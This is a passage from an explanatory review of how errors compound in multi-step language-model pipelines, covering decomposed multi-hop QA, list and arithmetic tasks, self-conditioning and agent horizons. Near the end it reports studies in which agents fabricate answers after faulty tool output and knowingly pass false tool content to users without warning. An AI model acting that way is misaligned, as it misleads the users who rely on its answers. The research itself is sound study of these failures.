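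Still, accuracy fell more slowly than the product rule predicts, especially for the smallest model. The decline was also uneven: the 2B and 4B models lost less than 2 points between two and three hops and more than 12 between three and four. If every step were equally accurate, the larger loss would come between two and three hops. The comparison does not isolate depth, because each hop count has its own set of questions (1,252 for two hops, 760 for three and 405 for four), and the sets may differ in other ways. A later subquestion can also refer to any earlier answer, so a four-hop question does not always form a chain of depth four.

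Direct accuracy hardly changed with the number of hops. It should have dropped as hops were added if the models had worked through every hop internally, with some chance of failure at each. This suggests that the models reached many of their correct direct answers in some other way.

On the rewritten passages, GPT-4 answered 53 percent of two-hop, 45 percent of three-hop and 42 percent of four-hop questions correctly when its prompt included the subquestions, according to Wu and colleagues. Without them, it answered 44, 41 and 38 percent correctly. The subquestions again helped most at two hops, and accuracy again fell by less than repeated multiplication would suggest.

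In both studies, the subquestions came from the dataset, so the scores exclude most errors caused by splitting a question badly. A pipeline that writes its own subquestions would probably do worse.

### Where the first error falls

When every step in a chain has the same accuracy, the first error is most likely to occur at the first step, because a later step can only be the first to fail if all the steps before it succeeded. With four steps and a step accuracy of 0.8, the first error occurs at step one in 34 percent of failed runs, step two in 27 percent, step three in 22 percent and step four in 17 percent.

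A manual count by Wu and colleagues fits this pattern. Of 20 four-hop questions that GPT-4 got wrong, they traced nine failures to the first subquestion, five to the second, and four to the third or fourth. These numbers add up to 18, but Wu and colleagues also report that 11 cases remained after the first nine, which would leave six for the third and fourth subquestions instead of four. The missing two may be questions where every subanswer was right and only the final answer was wrong, or the total may be a mistake. With only 20 cases, the true share of failures at the first subquestion could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds.

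Shin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a much larger set. They had the models answer 512 training questions at each hop count through subquestions, and compared every step with the dataset's answers. Among the 9B model's wrong final answers, the first error was at the last step in 88 percent of two-hop cases, 63 percent of three-hop cases and 47 percent of four-hop cases. An even spread over the steps would give 50, 33 and 25 percent.

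The last step in this pipeline receives the original question as well as the last subquestion, so it has to find the last fact and also work out the final answer. The earlier steps are closer to the single-hop questions the models were trained on. Across the two studies, the step where chains usually break therefore depends on how the pipeline divides the work.

In the chemistry study, Astaraki and colleagues call an error a *composition failure* if the search had returned the evidence for the right answer but the model named another entity, gave a vague answer or merged several entities into one. On average, 87 percent of wrong answers were composition failures, with a range from 72 percent for GPT-5 to 96 percent for Mistral Large. On a stricter count, which required the search to have covered every hop, the average was 58.6 percent of all errors.

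Even the stricter figure may overstate how often models fail to combine facts they were given. Astaraki and colleagues count a hop as covered if any returned passage mentions its key entity or relationship. A passage can mention a compound without giving the property that the question asks about, and the hop is then counted as covered even though the model was missing a fact.

Some pipelines also fail because they skip a step they needed. In the same study, each model decided when to stop searching. Runs that stopped before gathering enough evidence reached the right answer 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for runs that stopped at a suitable point. Several models, GPT-5 most of all, stopped too early more often as the number of hops grew. Multiplying step accuracies leaves out this added source of error in longer questions because it assumes that every step takes place.

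### When the next search lacks a name

A chain can also fail between two steps that would each have succeeded separately. Suppose the first step correctly names George III, but the second subquestion is "What year did this king die?" A search engine given only that question cannot identify the king. It may return passages about several monarchs, and the model may then take a date from the wrong passage.

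Search can miss relevant material when a later subquestion leaves out a name it needs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this problem *lost-in-retrieval* in *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*. They had a model split 300 questions from each of three datasets into subquestions, then checked how much of the relevant material appeared in the top two search results. The share was on average 18 percent lower for the second subquestion than for the first. The first usually contained a specific name, while the second often used a phrase like "this author" instead.

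Testing each step separately would not reveal the problem. In such a test, the pipeline will date the deaths of named kings with high accuracy, because the test questions contain the names. The first subanswer was right, and the error came from how the question was split.

Zhu and colleagues propose rewriting each subquestion before the search. Their system, ChainRAG, looks for pronouns such as "this" or "they" and asks a model to replace them with the name from the earlier answer. This makes the second search depend more heavily on the first answer. If the first step wrongly named George II, the second search would return good passages about the wrong king, and nothing in them would look wrong.

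Splitting a question without such a repair can lower accuracy. With GLM-4-Plus on MuSiQue, adding question decomposition to a simple search pipeline reduced the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 38 to 30. ChainRAG reached 52 with the same model. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B gained about 7 points from decomposition without the repair. ChainRAG also changes how the search works, so the rewriting may account for only part of its gain.

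Zhu and colleagues also compared two ways to produce the final answer. In one, the last step receives only the subquestions and their answers. In the other, it receives the sentences that the searches found, without the subanswers. The second method protects the last step from a wrong subanswer but gives it more irrelevant text to read. Neither method was better on every dataset. With GLM-4-Plus, the sentences gave a higher F1 score on HotpotQA (64 against 55), while the subanswers were slightly better on MuSiQue (52 against 49).

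The chemistry study may show the same problem. Astaraki and colleagues checked whether each new search query kept at least one key entity from the model's previous partial answer. GPT-4o's second query kept none in 47 percent of cases. They interpret this as the model abandoning a weak first guess, and point out that the rate falls in later rounds. But a query that had lost its subject would also be counted, and the rate could fall because runs that need no further search drop out. Someone would have to read the queries to tell which explanation is right.

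### Right answers after wrong subanswers

Many runs reach the right final answer despite a wrong subanswer. This was already known for question-answering systems that predate current language models. In 2020, Tang and colleagues wrote subquestions for HotpotQA and had people check them. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, three leading systems often answered a multi-hop question correctly but failed on its subquestions. One of the three was DecompRC, built by Min and colleagues in 2019.

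The usual explanation is a *shortcut*, a way to reach the answer that skips some of the hops. If only one of the supplied passages gives a king's year of death, a model can answer the proclamation question without identifying who issued the proclamation. It only needs to recognize that the answer is a year of death. When a question compares two things, a guess is right half the time. The model may also have memorized the answer to the whole question during training.

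Wu and colleagues rewrote their passages to prevent models from answering from memory. In a separate test, they rewrote passages from HotpotQA in two stages. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71 percent with the original passages to 66 percent after they replaced the names and key phrases, and to 63 percent after they also paraphrased the text. Part of that drop probably occurred because GPT-4 could rely less on memory, although automatic rewriting can also make a passage harder to follow.

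Models still sometimes took shortcuts, reaching the right answer despite a wrong subanswer. Of 20 four-hop questions that GPT-4 answered correctly, about four had a wrong subanswer. In the larger set of two-hop questions, 18 percent of GPT-4's right answers came with at least one wrong subanswer, compared with 57 percent for GPT-3.5. When both subanswers were wrong, GPT-4 got the main question right only 2 percent of the time, but Google's Gemini-pro did so 29 percent of the time. A high rate of right answers after wrong subanswers therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a better model.

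Missing evidence did not always lead to failure in the chemistry study either. Astaraki and colleagues looked only at questions that a model could not answer from memory. The models were right 78 percent of the time when the search covered every hop and 49 percent of the time when it missed at least one. Searches probably miss hops more often on harder questions, so a missing hop may itself reduce accuracy by less than this difference suggests.

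We can estimate a recovery rate from the MuSiQue audit. For two-hop questions, Shin and colleagues report how often the first answer was wrong and how many of the wrong final answers began with that error. From these figures, we can calculate how often the final answer was right after a right first answer and after a wrong one. The table compares these rates, in percent, with the accuracy of direct answers to the same questions.

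| Model | Last step right after a right first answer | Last step right after a wrong first answer | Direct answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 47 | 29 | 29 |
| 4B | 62 | 46 | 45 |
| 9B | 66 | 54 | 53 |

The last step did about as well after a wrong subanswer as the same model did with no subanswer, which is the case r = u(X₀) considered earlier. This makes sense because the last step in this pipeline also receives the passages and the original question.

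The close match may be partly luck. Questions that the model gets wrong at the first step are harder, which would lower the estimated recovery rate. The audit was also strict about the wording of intermediate answers, which would raise it. The figures don't show how often the model noticed the wrong subanswer.

Shortcuts make errors appear to compound less than they do. In the audit, this was clearest for the 9B model. As the number of hops increased, the percentage of runs in which every step matched the dataset's answer fell steeply, while the percentage with a correct final answer rose slightly.

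| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step right | 56.3 | 47.9 | 33.7 |
| Final answer right | 65.2 | 66.5 | 70.5 |

The model received further training between the columns, which may explain why final accuracy rose. The rows differ partly because steps are scored more strictly than final answers. When final answers are held to the same standard, four-hop final accuracy drops from 70.5 to 60.8 percent, still far above 33.7.

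Final accuracy stays level as questions gain hops, but more runs contain a wrong step, so a larger share of the right answers comes from runs with one. In the audit, runs with at least one mismatched step produced 14 percent of the right answers at two hops, 28 percent at three and 52 percent at four.

This matters when someone uses final accuracy to estimate how a longer chain would perform. If a four-step chain reaches the right answer in 70.5 percent of runs and no run recovers from a wrong step, each step must be right about 92 percent of the time, and ten such steps would all be right in 42 percent of runs. But if all four steps are right in only 33.7 percent of runs, the average step accuracy is about 76 percent, and ten steps would all be right in 7 percent of runs. The second estimate is too low to the extent that the audit rejected correct steps for their wording. It is still more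 relevant to a pipeline like decomposed prompting, whose handlers never see the original question.

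## Accuracy as list, arithmetic and execution tasks get longer

Question answering is a poor way to measure how errors compound, because a four-hop question differs from a two-hop question in more than its number of steps. In tasks such as reversing a list or keeping a running total, an experimenter can add steps without changing what each step involves. A computer can compute the correct result at every stage, and a model is very unlikely to guess a string of twelve letters.

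### Joining letters and reversing lists

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on the letter task with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. They compared it with *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which worked examples show intermediate reasoning and the model writes its own reasoning and answer in a single response. The table gives the percentage of lists each method got right. The last row applies the product rule to least-to-most prompting, assuming that a list of n words takes n − 1 joining steps and that each step has the 0.98 accuracy implied by the four-word result.

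| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 84 | 69 | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Least-to-most | 94 | 88 | 83 | 76 | 74 |
| Product rule for least-to-most | 94 | 90 | 87 | 83 | 80 |

Both curves look roughly exponential. With each extra word, chain-of-thought prompting lost about 11 percent of its remaining successes and least-to-most prompting lost about 3 percent. Least-to-most accuracy fell slightly faster than the product rule predicts, which suggests that joining a letter to a long string was a little harder than joining it to a short one.

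Khot and colleagues made the letter task harder by asking for the letter at a given position in each word instead of the last one. The GPT-3 model they used often failed at this even for a single word, so they split the step again. One handler listed the letters with their positions, and another picked the right entry. Their examples had three words, and the test lists had up to five. Accuracy stayed close to 100 percent at every length with decomposed prompting but fell as the lists grew with chain-of-thought prompts.

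The gain could have come from the finer procedure alone, so they also tested the whole procedure as one long chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt and an equally detailed least-to-most prompt both did worse than the separate handlers, so the finer procedure can't be the whole explanation. Each handler also gets examples devoted to its own subtask and works from a shorter prompt, but the letter experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

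Shorter prompts probably mattered more in the list-reversal experiment. Every method used the same three example lists of three to five items, and the test lists had up to ten. Chain-of-thought prompting did not generalize to the longer lists. The recursive method did much better because it kept halving a list until the pieces were short enough for the model to reverse reliably. The recursion failed when Khot and colleagues wrote it out in a single prompt, which they attribute to the prompt's length and complexity. This experiment used a weaker model than the letter task, because a stronger model could already reverse the lists without help.

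### The accuracy of splitting, solving and merging

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the parts of a recursive pipeline separately, which allows a direct test of the product rule. They ran Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 100 problems at each of six list lengths. The main task was again to collect the letter at a given position from every word. The prompts contained examples of this task with other list lengths in one setting, and examples of unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and coding, in the other.

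The direct method used about as much computation as the pipeline, because it could sample several answers and choose the most consistent one. Direct answers did better on short lists. With examples unrelated to the task, the pipeline overtook chain-of-thought answers between 10 and 20 words. With examples of the task itself, it overtook least-to-most prompting between 20 and 50 words. On a second task, replacing each word with its length and then reversing the list, the crossover came between 5 and 7 words.

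The next table shows the accuracy of each part in the setting with unrelated examples. The paper reports the number of calls but not the shape of each tree, so the step counts are inferred. For example, the pipeline made 26 calls per problem at 70 words, which fits a list split into four parts and each part split into four again (5 splits, 16 solved sublists and 5 merges). The product is the accuracies of all these steps multiplied together.

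| Words | Split | Solve | Merge | Sublists solved | Merges | Product | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 9 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 16 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 16 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

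If these shapes are right, the trees for 20 to 90 words all have a depth of three, because the model solves a sublist, merges it with its neighbours, and then merges the results. Only the width changes, from two to four, but end-to-end accuracy fell from 71 to 11 percent because the wider trees contain more steps that must all succeed.

Splitting kept the solving step easy. For lists of 10 words or more, each sublist had about five words, and the model solved between 90 and 93 percent of them. Merging still got harder as lists grew, because the model always has to write out the whole answer in the last merge. Merge accuracy fell from 99 percent at 10 words to 81 percent at 90.

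The product rule predicts the general shape of the decline, but most of its estimates are too low. With 100 problems per length, chance could explain most of the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the one at 70 words, where the pipeline succeeded twice as often as predicted. One possible reason is that errors cluster. Every sublist in a problem asks for the same letter position, so if the model makes more errors on fourth letters than on first letters, its failures will be concentrated in fewer problems. Another is that some merge steps corrected wrong subanswers, as their prompt allowed.

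With examples of the letter task in the prompt, the steps were better and end-to-end accuracy was much higher.

| Words | Split | Solve | Merge | Calls per problem | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 15.4 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 20.2 | 0.80 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 9.2 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 9.7 | 0.45 |

Accuracy did not fall when the lists grew from 50 to 70 words. The pipeline made fewer than half as many calls and its steps were about as accurate, so it had fewer chances to fail. At 90 words, the number of calls hardly changed, but every kind of step became less accurate, and overall accuracy dropped to 45 percent. Task length therefore affects the result only through the number of steps and the accuracy of each, and a pipeline that chooses its own splits can change both.

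Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues illustrate a repair in a case where a subproblem had lost its data. At the merge, the model ignored the faulty subanswers and solved the whole problem directly. They do not report how often this happened.

A repair of this kind is about as reliable as a direct answer. This limits its value on long lists because, past the crossover, the model is worse at answering directly than at combining subanswers. The repair therefore helps most on short problems, where the pipeline has little advantage over answering directly.

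Passing text between steps can also add errors. In the setting with unrelated examples, the researchers had the model separate the letters with spaces. Without spaces, a later call may split the same string into different tokens than the earlier call produced, which can make the individual letters harder to handle.

### Expression trees passed on in words

List tasks pass exact strings from step to step, but many pipelines pass prose. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, measured how much of a nested structure survives when it is passed as prose. One model receives an arithmetic expression such as (A + B) × C and writes a short word problem that describes it without mathematical symbols. A second model reads only the word problem and writes the expression it describes. A computer algebra program then checks whether the two expressions are equivalent.

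The pipeline always has two steps, so its depth in the sense used here never changes. The expressions vary in size, from two to eight operators, and in *nesting depth*, from two to six levels of operations inside operations. The researchers built 2,450 expressions and tested all pairings of 16 models, with extended reasoning turned off.

When four leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the word problems, accuracy fell from 88 percent with three operators to 71 percent with eight. If each operator had the same independent chance of being preserved, the three-operator result would put that chance at 0.958, and the product rule would predict the same 71 percent for eight. For open models with at least 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 64 percent with two operators to 13 percent with eight, while the same calculation predicts 17 percent.

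The close match for the leading models may be partly luck, since only 25 expressions had three operators and only 10 had two. The accuracies are also averages over models of unequal skill, and such averaging normally makes accuracy fall more slowly than the product rule predicts. Larger expressions were probably harder per operator, which may have cancelled out this effect.

Deeper nesting had its own effect on accuracy. The accuracy of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, fell from between 53 and 63 percent at a nesting depth of two to 35 percent at a depth of five. At the same nesting depth, models did worse on expressions that branch to the right, such as A − (B − (C − D)), than on those that branch to the left, such as ((A − B) − C) − D. A story can describe the left-branching expression in the order someone would calculate it, but in the right-branching one, A can't be used until the rest has been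 calculated.

Suau and colleagues attribute a failure to the writer if none of the 16 readers recovered the original expression. By this test, at least 73.6 percent of all failures arose at the writing step. In a pipeline where the next call sees only the text, no later step can reliably recover the information lost in writing.

That share depends heavily on the weaker writers. When the leading models wrote the word problems, at least one other reader solved the same text in 60 to 97 percent of failures, so the text was solvable. Accuracy also depended heavily on which model did each step. The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, got 92.9 percent right, and another pair lost 60.4 points when the models swapped roles.

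A more exact format removed much of the loss. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85 to 88 percent of expressions from a structured notation, compared with 51 to 70 percent from word problems written by leading models. Some of the apparent compounding in a text pipeline may therefore come from the way steps pass on their results. Training also reduced the loss. After training on about 3,600 examples with the same operators and tree shapes, all ten open models wrote more recoverable word problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without such training. Training on a different set of operations also helped, but not enough to match Gemini.

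### Self-conditioning in a running sum

The product rule assumes that the hundredth step is as reliable as the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is easy at every step and requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total.

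A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Inherited errors therefore do not lower step accuracy. This makes the result easier to interpret than a fall in final accuracy, which would mix old errors with new ones.

All but the two smallest models in the first experiment got nearly every first step right, but by the fifteenth turn even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. To complete 15 turns without a mistake half the time, a model needs an average step accuracy of about 0.955. At a constant 0.99, its success rate would take 69 turns to fall to one half. Testing only the first step would therefore have given far too high an estimate of how long the model could continue. Testing number lookup and addition separately would also have been misleading, because the models were much more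 accurate at each operation alone than at the two combined.

Step accuracy could fall because the transcript gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in the same format. They set the share of wrong totals in this history and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so a long history lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when the history contained planted errors, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. The history was the same length in each case, so the errors caused the additional decline.

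The researchers suggest that self-conditioning results from how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting a likely continuation of its context, which is why it can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Wrong sums earlier in the context also act as examples, so the model is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Increasing model size helps with long contexts but does not remove self-conditioning. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors.

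The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. These models had further training that rewards correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also work through each turn afresh, with the reasoning from earlier turns removed, and their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Models that used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting still got worse as the planted error rate rose.

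Removing old turns from the context helped models that don't reason at length. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for more turns when its context held only the most recent ones, and a shorter window worked better than a longer one. This shows a benefit of shorter contexts more directly than the 2022 prompting experiments, because the task and the examples stayed the same. Removing old turns works here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. In a task that needs a fact from an early step, the model would lose that fact.

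Self-conditioning can therefore affect self-ask and least-to-most prompting, which both show the model its earlier answers. A handler in decomposed prompting cannot pick up a pattern of errors this way, but it can still receive a wrong input.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work, where a step may have several acceptable outcomes. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three tests of AI agents. They estimated that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) resembled self-conditioning. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. An agent could also loop like this because it lacks a better strategy, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the experiment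 with planted errors.

Reasoning also raised the number of additions a model could do in one response. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably do more than six when it answered directly, while GPT-5, with reasoning, did 2,176 correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432. If the product rule held, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 additions, and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. But a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, so these runs may not be chains of that many steps.

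### When accuracy drops faster than exponentially

If step accuracy falls as a task gets longer, overall accuracy falls faster than the product rule's exponential curve. *How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in five leading models of that year, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to produce a whole answer in one response, without running code or searching the web.

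One task was to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. Another was to add two integers with the same number of digits. A third was to multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. Accuracy was high for short strings, then dropped steeply, often between 10 and 100 symbols.

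Hou and colleagues fit the curves with a formula in which N is the length of the answer:

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × α^(N − 1) × N)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate per symbol, and α describes how that rate grows with length. If α is 1, the error rate is constant and the formula is the product rule. If α is above 1, each additional symbol raises the error rate for the entire string. The table shows the effect of a small increase in α, using a made-up basic error rate of 0.001.

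| Length of the answer | Accuracy with α = 1 | Accuracy with α = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

In letter replacement, each new letter depends only on the letter at the same position in the original string, so an earlier wrong letter doesn't give a later step a wrong input. Inherited errors therefore cannot explain the result for this task, and the model must be introducing errors more often in longer strings.

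To explain this, Hou and colleagues borrow a model from statistical physics. They treat each symbol as correct or incorrect and assume that every symbol has a small random influence on the others, through the mechanism that lets a language model draw on all the text in its context. Their theory gives approximately the same formula. But a good fit to overall accuracy does not confirm this explanation, because a language model that loses its place in a long string and skips or repeats a letter could produce a similar drop. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong sums to see whether they caused more errors, but Hou and colleagues did not do the same with wrong letters.

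The formula helps explain why dividing a long task into shorter calls can improve accuracy. With α = 1.05 in the example above, one call gets a string of 60 symbols right 34 percent of the time. Three calls of 20 symbols each are all correct 86 percent of the time, because each call starts again at the low error rate. With α = 1, the accuracy is 94 percent either way, so dividing the task gains nothing. Hou and colleagues suggest that methods with several calls work for this reason.

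Joining the pieces can introduce errors, so splitting can lower accuracy on short strings while raising it on long ones, a crossover like the one Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found. Suppose a merge succeeds 97 percent of the time. Splitting a string of 20 symbols in half then lowers accuracy from 95 to 94 percent, but splitting a string of 60 into three raises it from 34 to 83 percent. Shorter calls can therefore improve accuracy even if the model is no better at handling any single symbol.

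### A test of the constant failure rate on agent tasks

AI agents carry out long tasks, such as programming, by choosing their own steps. Nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take, so METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *50 percent horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, and its *80 percent horizon* is the length it completes 80 percent of the time.

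In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed interpreting these results as a constant failure rate, where the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, however good the model is.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 do not fit a constant failure rate. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant rate would put its 80 percent horizon at about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes, about 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon. The model failed on short tasks far more often than a constant rate would suggest, given how well it did on long ones.

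Unequal difficulty could produce this result on its own. Two tasks that each take a person half an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Suppose that the model's chance of success halves with every 16 minutes of task length for a quarter of tasks, and with every 8 hours 14 minutes for the rest. Each group has a constant failure rate, but together they give an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, as in the data. Almost all the early failures come from the difficult quarter, and the curve then falls slowly because the remaining tasks are easier for the model.

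The example shows that unequal difficulty is enough to bend the curve. Recovery from errors would bend it in the same direction, and we can't tell the two causes apart from final scores alone. Running each task many times would show how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

A failure rate that rises during a task would have the opposite effect. In the example with α = 1.05, accuracy falls to 80 percent at a length of about 37 and to 50 percent at about 53, a ratio of 0.70. The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't rule out self-conditioning or other decline within a run. If these occur, the differences in difficulty or the recovery must be even larger to outweigh them.

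## Whether the receiving step notices a wrong subanswer

A pipeline can reach the right answer after a wrong subanswer even if no step detects the error. Suppose the first step of the proclamation chain names George II instead of George III, but the next step still returns 1820, the year George III died. The second step may have detected the error from the fact that George II died before the proclamation was issued. It may have ignored the name and worked from the original question. Or it may have used the wrong name but returned George III's date by mistake, so that the second error cancelled the first.

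The recovery rate rises whether the receiving step catches the error, solves the task afresh, or makes another error that cancels the first, but only a step that catches the error can request a correction or warn the user. Solving the task afresh gives up the benefit of splitting it, and errors cancel only by luck.

The final answer alone doesn't show which of these happened. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning, then scores the rest of the reasoning and the final answer separately. The separate scores reveal runs where the answer is right although the written reasoning never corrected the mistake. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, point out that a flawed search can lead to the right answer by coincidence, and that training on final answers alone rewards such runs. They instead trained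 a separate model to judge the logic and evidence of each step.

What a parent can catch depends on what it sees. One that receives only "1760" has nothing to compare the year with.

### Subanswers alone

A parent that sees only subanswers can reject one that looks broken, such as an error message or a year with five digits. Tests of AI agents that use tools suggest that models handle broken inputs much better than plausible wrong ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the responses that five agents received from their tools. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 runs out of 10 when a tool visibly failed, depending on the type of failure, but between 4.2 and 5.2 when it returned faulty data.

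*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar pattern and calls it *silent ingestion*. In 554 of 609 runs with a fault, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, which the paper interprets as a sign that the agent accepted the bad data. About 28 percent of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Counting repeated calls is an indirect measure, because an agent could notice a problem and work around it without repeating the call.

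Even a step that checks its sources can miss an inherited error if it doesn't have the original question. *THOR* (2026) gives the example "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?" If the first step names Peter Jackson, who directed the films, the next step looks up Jackson's education. A checker that tests only whether the passages support that step's answer may accept the answer, because the passages do describe Jackson's education.

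Leaving out the question matters less when the inputs are complete attempts at the same problem. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a small model, Gemma 3 4B, combined several solutions to each mathematics problem in a set. Including the problem in the prompt changed the result by only 0.004. The model can usually work out the problem from complete solutions, and it can compare them with one another, whereas a single subanswer such as "1760" doesn't show what was asked and leaves the model nothing to compare it with.

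### Subanswers with the original question

A parent that also has the question could compare the subanswer with what it already knows. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how often models do this. They gave 14 models three kinds of task and altered the tools' outputs. In the summarizing task, a second model summarized each document in five sentences, and the experimenters replaced one main claim with a false one. For example, a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, now described it as using convolution instead of attention. In the arithmetic task, they increased or decreased the result of a calculation by a factor of up to two, and reversed its sign half the time.

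The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which the agent put the false content into its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives average percentages, including results from three harder tasks.

| Task and tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, web search | 68.0 | 56.4 |
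| Summaries, second model | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Arithmetic, code execution | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| MuSiQue questions, web search | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Questions on long documents, second model | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics word problems, code execution | 21.5 | 21.4 |

An agent uses a tool to learn things it doesn't know, so a high adoption rate alone doesn't show poor judgement. The override rate is more informative. When given a wrong result on arithmetic problems they could usually solve alone, the models adopted it a third of the time, so they were right at most two thirds of the time. The parent's recovery rate r was therefore well below u(X₀), its accuracy when it answers directly.

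In the MuSiQue audit by Shin and colleagues, by contrast, the last step did about as well after a wrong subanswer as with none. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The audit examined errors the model made naturally, and its last step received the source passages and a warning that earlier answers might be incorrect. Yang and colleagues' agents received no such warning in the main test, and the experimenters had rewritten the search results to support the false answer.

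Newer and larger models had the same problem. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33 and 40 percent.

Agents adopted obvious errors less often, but when the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, they still adopted it 12.6 percent of the time. They also adopted arithmetic results less often when the sign was wrong. In the arithmetic task, agents accepted a wrong number from a tool much more often than the same number from the user or from background text in the prompt.

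Agents did not always act on the problems they noticed. They often made extra tool calls when the returned content was false. Some questioned the content in their written reasoning and stated the correct answer, then passed the false content to the user anyway, rarely with a warning. If the next step in a pipeline receives only the final answer, doubts expressed in the reasoning cannot affect it.

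A parent can do better when it has several sets of subanswers to compare. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this idea. A model answered each question through five separate chains of subquestions, and a final call then read the original question and all the subquestions with their answers, but not the passages behind them. The paper also tested a final call that read only one chain. The table compares both with self-ask and with a majority vote among the five final answers. Scores are F1 for HotpotQA and percentage correct for StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, and FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset.

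| Dataset | Self-ask | Vote over five chains | One chain reread | Five chains reread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.2 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | 69.3 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| FEVEROUS | 66.0 | 67.9 | 65.1 | 69.4 |

On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came from rereading the question and subanswers in a single chain. On the other two datasets, it came mainly from having several chains. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), about a system for physics olympiad problems, offers one reason: it is easier to find the wrong one of two conflicting solutions than to judge whether a single solution is wrong. But extra chains also add facts, and the scores do not separate this benefit from that of rejecting wrong subanswers.

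### Subanswers with the source passages

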